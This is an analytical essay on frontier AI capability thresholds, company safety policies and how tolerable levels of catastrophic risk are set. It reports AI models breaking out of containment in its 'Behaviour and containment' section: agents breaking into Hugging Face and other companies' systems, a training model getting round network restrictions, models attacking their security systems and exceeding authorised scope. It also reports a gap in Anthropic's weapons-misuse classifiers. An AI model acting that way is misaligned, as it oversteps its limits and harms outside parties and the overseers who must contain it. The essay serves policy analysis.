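Anthropic's threshold for AI research contains a number, so it should be easier to apply than a threshold of "significant" uplift. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways of meeting it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost. The second is for AI systems to improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier rate, with automated research plausibly accounting for much of the doubling.

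In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold referred to a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. The two measures can differ widely. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Progress had sped up by a factor of only about 1.9.

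In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not.

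METR's own estimate of 1.9 has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If we read that interval as a probability distribution, there is a roughly 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. METR measured scores on an index of benchmarks, which is not quite what Anthropic's policy refers to, but a precise threshold helps little when the measurement is this uncertain. Under the rule OpenAI used for Astra, a 40% chance would surely have counted as crossing the threshold. In August, Anthropic treated similar doubts as a reason to say it had not crossed its threshold.

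Anthropic changed its position on 10 November, when it wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it had determined that it met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for its new Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold. As Zinner points out, both can be true, because the policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects as well as on what it observes. This provision is sensible because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had in the past noticed such an acceleration only afterwards.

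Acting on forecasts makes the threshold harder for outsiders to check, though, and checkability was one of the main arguments for limiting capabilities. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but a company could give it whenever it wanted to keep a threshold decision private.

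### Anthropic's pledge to pause

When Anthropic declared this threshold met, it said it was still evaluating the implications. The consequences would have been clearer under its older policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the older policy listed the safeguards Anthropic needed at each capability level and committed it to pause if it couldn't provide them.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Firstpost quotes the company as blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The new policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

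The person who led the rewrite defended it in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In a LessWrong discussion of the same title, a critic replied that the old policy was plainly unconditional and that making it conditional was a massive change. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word.

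Anthropic has an argument about risk as well as one about business. If one of the ten developers in the earlier example paused, the total yearly risk would fall only from about 1% to 0.9%. The company that pauses bears the whole cost, and its competitors may take its customers and staff. But the other nine could make the same argument, and then nobody would pause. A threshold that depends on what competitors do is also a poor stand-in for a risk tolerance, because a model doesn't become safer when another company releases a similar one.

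Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic for explaining the change at length, which the other companies that weakened their commitments did not do. They also note that the previous version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same abilities without equivalent protection. The pledge was therefore less firm than many people believed, but without it, readers have much less idea of what Anthropic would do.

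### Behaviour and containment

The clearest failures of 2026 had more to do with what models did during testing than with how companies rated them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached the internet and entered real companies' systems without permission, according to *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* (Protos). *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* (Tahiti Infos) reports that Google and Meta have also had models do unplanned or forbidden things during tests, and that none of the four companies' cases has had significant consequences so far.

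The break-ins required hacking ability, but the models also had to go beyond their assigned tasks, and the barriers around them had to fail. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model as Critical. Its framework requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, so the threshold was set too high to prevent the incident. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have stopped it.

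The threat models also had gaps. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi) finds it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of the core threat models in its August report. Anthropic argues that cyberattacks alone would not be catastrophic enough to qualify. That may be right, but a company that tests whether its models can help with weapons or speed up AI research may not notice that they have started entering other people's computers.

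OpenAI then built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Sol as High and Astra as Critical, so Astra faces stricter requirements under OpenAI's framework even though it behaved better in this test.

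This test is not enough to conclude that Astra is safe in this respect. OpenAI ran it itself, it covers one kind of situation, and another test could reverse the models' ranking.

On 20 September a model in training got round restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI explains why isolating a model is not enough and why it now also relies on safety cases. Khlaaf and Myers West would presumably ask what numerical target those safety cases have to meet.

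OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised in September, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A capability threshold can't explain this decision, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra when it was already at the company's highest level for cybersecurity, and its successor had no higher level to reach.

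### The safeguards and delays that followed

Developers can fairly reply that their thresholds have led to safeguards and delays, which is what they designed them to do.

| Event in 2026 | Ability or behaviour | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Ability | Paused some work on Astra, delayed parts of its release and restricted its cyber features |
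| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Both | Paused some training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August |
| An OpenAI model got round its network restrictions | Both | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond its authorised scope in tests | Behaviour | Shelved the October release |
| Anthropic expected the pace of AI progress to double | Ability | Declared its threshold met and began evaluating the implications |

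Astra is the best evidence that capability thresholds have held. OpenAI recognised the ability before release, strengthened its protections and kept the most dangerous features from most users. It also accepted a large computing overhead for the new monitoring, which *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts at about 20%. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI followed the same pattern in November with GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical and released only to vetted customers.

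It is harder to say how much of this OpenAI would have done without a threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for the company's measures, and a company whose agents had just broken into someone else's systems would probably tighten its security anyway. The biology safeguards of June 2025 are easier to attribute to a threshold, because OpenAI announced them as its models approached one and didn't cite an incident.

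So far the companies' capability thresholds have mostly prompted them to add protection, and none has kept a model off the market for long. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after saying that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. Anthropic has slowed the development of new models by six weeks and will review the arrangement in January, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the slowdown was not a response to incidents.

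The strength of the protection therefore matters more than the threshold itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has reached CB-1, the company's lower level for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2. Protection at CB-1 depends heavily on classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, and it raised its estimate of the risk from known weapons as a result.

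In the invented example, safeguards that deny help to 79% of attempts keep the risk from the 80%-scoring model at 1% a year. If they failed completely for eleven months and nobody noticed, the risk for that year would be about 3.75%, even though the company had applied its threshold correctly throughout. Anthropic has since built an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers. It met this goal in October, ahead of its January deadline, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

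Outside assessments are also expanding beyond capability. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes OpenAI bringing in METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Capability tests measure none of these, though the risk from a model above a threshold depends heavily on all of them.

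## What level of risk would be tolerable, and who has set one

Outside assessors can estimate how much risk a model adds, but someone must decide how much is tolerable before a company can derive a capability threshold from that tolerance. Regulators in other fields have made such decisions many times. Koessler and colleagues found no good general guidance on how to make them, so they looked at what those regulators had done.

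### How other fields chose a number

Some regulators judge what risk is tolerable by looking at the risks people already take. Britain's health and safety regulator considered everyday activities such as driving, and the NRC compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. This approach suits risks that people choose and benefit from, as drivers do, but most of the people an AI-assisted epidemic would reach have not chosen that risk.

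It suits extinction even less. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity would accept of extinction, because new generations replace those who die.

Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from another industry or country. This probably explains why so many limit one person's yearly risk of death to 1 in a million.

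Very few regulators have systematically weighed costs against benefits when setting a tolerable level of risk. Shipping regulators are the main exception. They started with aviation, which has good accident statistics and an excellent safety record, and calculated its benefit per death, measuring benefit by company revenue. They then applied the same ratio to ships.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that aviation earns $1 billion for each death. At that rate, a shipping business with revenue of $200 million could cause one expected death every five years. An AI company with revenue of $50 billion could cause 50 a year, which allows a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of killing a million people. If its revenue doubled, so would the permitted risk. Koessler and colleagues worry instead that this method would permit too little risk, since revenue leaves out many of the benefits of AI, such as basic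 scientific advances. They still think regulators may have to weigh costs and benefits for AI, because there may be no other industry with comparable benefits.

Limits on acceptable risk vary enormously for accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

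| Accident killing 1,000 people | Acceptable yearly probability | Unacceptable yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in a billion |

An accident of this size with a yearly probability of 1 in 100 million would be easily acceptable by the British figures and unacceptable by the Swiss ones. The limits may differ partly because they cover different things, since a limit for a single tunnel should be lower than one for all the lorries in a country. But even if that explained a factor of 1,000, the limits would still differ by a factor of 100. A developer who copies a limit from another field can therefore largely determine whether a risk counts as acceptable by choosing which country's limit to copy.

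### Numbers proposed for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a limit on the risk of human extinction. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he takes 1 in 10 million a year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. From this, he concludes that the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion, and that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

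He starts from a figure a thousand times stricter than the NRC's limit for core damage, which is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. If he had started from the NRC's limit, the same reasoning would allow a chance of extinction between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 a year.

However, he makes the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter than the one for a meltdown, which is lenient given that extinction would kill eight billion people. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people and the limit shrank in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for extinction would be about 1 in 80 trillion a year. So the analogy with nuclear power supports being much more careful about extinction than about a meltdown, which few people would dispute, but it doesn't determine how strict the limit should be.

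Weighing costs and benefits can lead to a completely different answer. Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner, acting for all of humanity, would accept in exchange for the much faster growth that a fully automated economy might bring. This depends heavily on how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already well off. They measure the value of consuming C, in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, as

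u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where θ is the degree of risk aversion. If θ is greater than 1, the value can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become. If θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, which has no upper limit.

Suppose that people now consume ten times the minimum, and that the planner discounts the future by 2% a year. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without advanced AI, the figure Growiec and Prettner use, and by 25% with it. Extinction, if it happens, happens at the start and has a value of zero. With θ = 2, the discounted average value of the future is 0.947 without advanced AI and 0.993 with it. The planner takes the gamble only if

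(1 − p) × 0.993 > 0.947

so the highest acceptable probability of extinction, p, is about 4.6%. With θ = 1, the two values are 3.18 and 14.80, and the planner would accept a risk of up to 79%. If θ is 2 and the discount rate is 0.2%, the highest acceptable risk is about 1%.

These are illustrative calculations, not Growiec and Prettner's results. Growiec and Prettner think θ is greater than 1, as most empirical estimates suggest, and find that a planner may then prefer not to develop such AI if the risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero. They also urge caution because the formula uses the same number for how people spread their consumption over time and for how much extinction risk humanity should accept, and nobody knows whether the two are related. The method can give anything from 1% to 79%, so it can't establish how much risk is tolerable, but it helps explain why people who expect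 enormous benefits from AI may accept risks that others find outrageous.

Most other published numbers are examples of how to word a limit, such as SaferAI's 10% yearly chance of damage to critical infrastructure. Raman and colleagues, also at Berkeley, recommend limits for eight kinds of risk, from weapons to mass unemployment, but they state almost all of them in words. Their limit for weapons is reached when a model is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as the scientific literature. Their example of how to add likelihoods uses x%, y% and z% instead of numbers.

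They suggest a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. They also describe two ways to compare a measured uplift with a limit. A developer can check that either the average or the upper end of the confidence interval is below the limit.

This choice would matter for the laboratory trial with 153 novices, which produced a pooled estimate of a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the limit were a doubling, the models would pass when judged by the pooled estimate but fail when judged by the upper end of the interval. Raman and colleagues would want a larger study in that case.

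They consider intolerable risks absolute, so no benefit could justify accepting one. That rules out using the shipping regulators' method for the worst outcomes.

### The gap between the limits and the estimates

Many people who work on AI put the risk far above any limit borrowed from another industry. In a 2023 survey reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Among company heads, Google's Sundar Pichai has estimated 10% and Anthropic's Dario Amodei 25%. By contrast, *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yann LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%.

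Most of these estimates have no stated time period, and people define the catastrophe differently. The table spreads each estimate evenly over a hundred years so that we can compare it with Russell's yearly limit.

| Estimate | Probability | Yearly chance | Times above 1 in 100 million | Times above 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun (upper end) | 0.01% | 1 in a million | 100 | 1,000 |
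| Experienced forecasters, 2022 median | 0.38% | 1 in 26,000 | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| AI researchers, 2023 median | 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 51,000 | 510,000 |
| Pichai | 10% | 1 in 950 | 105,000 | 1.05 million |
| Amodei | 25% | 1 in 350 | 290,000 | 2.9 million |

Russell's claim that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous matches the row for 10%. If we accept both his limit and the researchers' median, nobody should be building these systems. Russell agrees, and in October 2025 he signed a letter that called for a ban.

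Safeguards would be very unlikely to close the gap between the researchers' median and the looser of Russell's two limits, which would require reducing the risk by a factor of 51,000. Three layers of safeguards that each stop 98% of failures would reduce it by a factor of 125,000 (50 × 50 × 50) if they failed independently. But, as with aviation software, nobody could run enough tests to show that they do. The researchers presumably also took into account the safeguards they expect, so these layers would have to be added to those.

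A capability threshold derived from such a limit would have to be very low. Developers could satisfy it only by showing that a model lacks some ability that every route to extinction requires.

The estimates are opinions, as the sceptics point out. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that forecasters and specialists differ by about a factor of ten. Its own estimate comes from asking 241 language models, which were probably repeating what people have written. The choice between human estimates hardly matters for Russell's limit, because even the upper end of LeCun's is 100 times that limit, although he may well mean something much smaller.

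The choice of limit matters more. The planner who accepts a risk of 4.6% would go ahead on the forecasters' estimate of 0.38% but refuse on the researchers' 5%, so better evidence about the risk would be very useful to that planner. Someone who accepts Russell's limit would refuse on either estimate, and new evidence would change that decision only if it lowered the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude.

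### What surveys have asked

Surveys of the public mostly ask how likely people think a catastrophe is, not what probability they would accept. The answers vary widely. The audience at a public Harvard event on AI risk gave an average estimate of 50.5% before the discussion, but they had chosen to attend and may not represent the public. Even a representative estimate would not show what risk people would tolerate, because two people who both believe the risk is 5% may disagree about whether that is acceptable. To measure tolerance, a survey would also have to describe what people would gain from AI.

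Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) carried out the most detailed survey on thresholds, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, with the OECD. They invited 379 experts, and 166 answered. These respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
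| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts were more comfortable with the idea of a threshold than with putting a number on it. About a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be at least partly quantitative, the highest share of neutral answers for any statement. None of the statements proposed a specific level of risk, so the survey can't show whether the experts would have agreed on one.

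Cost-benefit analysis had the most support as a way to justify a risk tolerance, followed by expert opinion and limits from other industries. People's own preferences had the least. The public also ranked last among six groups that might give input on thresholds, behind even AI companies. The public would bear most of the risk, though experts may doubt that people can judge such small probabilities.

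On the central question of whether developers should derive capability thresholds from a risk tolerance, experts from companies gave an average rating of about −0.1, compared with 0.7 for everyone else. Companies may prefer limits that don't tie them to a number. A more charitable explanation is that people who have tried to estimate these risks trust the estimates less.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have made thresholds seem more popular than they are. They also ran an open consultation with 45 participants. One objection raised there was that nobody knows, or can agree on, how to determine the probability.

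### What the law has fixed

The EU's AI Act requires measures for the most capable general-purpose models to take account of the severity and probability of the risks, but it doesn't specify an acceptable probability. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply, leaves that choice to them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, compared the Code with the companies' frameworks. It reports that signatories agree to set and justify clear, measurable thresholds for acceptable risk for each large-scale risk they identify, and to add safety margins in case an estimate is wrong or a safeguard fails.

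Each company therefore picks its own level of tolerable risk and then explains it. Because the Code makes risk estimates optional, a signatory could apparently comply without stating any probability. A safety margin is also useful only if the underlying limit is reasonable, and two companies could add the same twofold margin to limits that differ by a factor of 1,000.

The companies have explained their choices poorly. In the 2025 policy that the Future of Life Institute examined, Anthropic said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". xAI's limit for loss of control was that its models should lie less than half the time on a test called MASK. xAI did not explain in its framework how this rate related to any way people might lose control of a model, or why half was low enough.

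*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies' frameworks with international standards for risk management. Under the standards, an organisation should decide in advance how it will define and measure likelihood and consequences, and how it will deal with several risks at once. The companies rarely justify their thresholds, and it is unclear whether equivalent levels for different dangers allow the same amount of risk. Anthropic gave one of the clearest explanations, saying that it loosely modelled its levels on the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Those rules describe precautions, so Anthropic had no probability to copy from them.

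American state laws are more exact about the size of the harm. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act also defines the harm by casualties and dollars. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says he and his colleagues used the same figures to define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack because they appear in frontier AI laws.

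Both states' laws specify a severity of harm but not a likelihood, so each company has to set the likelihood itself. "Foreseeable and material" excludes far-fetched or trivial risks, but a company could apply it to a yearly probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. By comparison, Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly probability above 1 in 100,000 unacceptable for an accident that kills 100 people or more.

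At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI, according to OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*. They intended to do so before the AI Action Summit in France in February 2025, but specialists were still discussing whether thresholds would be useful when that summit took place.

### Who should choose the level

The main argument for having regulators set the level of risk is that the people who choose it should not be the ones who profit from it. A company head who accepts a 10% risk for the benefits also accepts it on behalf of everyone else. Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders and company heads will probably make the decision about very advanced AI, and that these people seem unusually willing to take risks. Competition may also push them to go ahead against their own judgement.

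Some company heads apparently want regulators to step in. Russell told NDTV that one of them had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. This is weak evidence, since it is a second-hand account of an unnamed person. Russell himself wants governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence.

Knowing a model well doesn't qualify anyone to decide how many deaths would be acceptable. Developers do have practical arguments for choosing the level themselves. They know their models best, and they can revise a limit in weeks, whereas the NRC adopted its final safety goals in 1986, 32 years after the law that required adequate protection. In Fortune (2026), Russell also worries that governments are struggling to keep up with the technology. But these arguments mostly concern how to estimate a risk and keep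 it low, rather than how much risk to accept.

Raman and colleagues want governments to set acceptable levels of harm and developers to show that their models stay within them. They cite a study in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the limits. Separating the two tasks makes sense, but it still requires a regulator who can check the developers' estimates.

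Another difficulty is that countries will choose different limits. Raman and colleagues point out that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poorer one. The British and Swiss limits differ by a factor of 100,000 even though both countries are rich.

This is not a problem for a tunnel, because the people near it live under the limit their own government chose. A frontier model can harm people anywhere. A country with a strict limit can keep a model off its own market, but that won't protect its residents from an epidemic that someone starts abroad with the model's help. Their risk would depend largely on the loosest limit among countries with a frontier developer.
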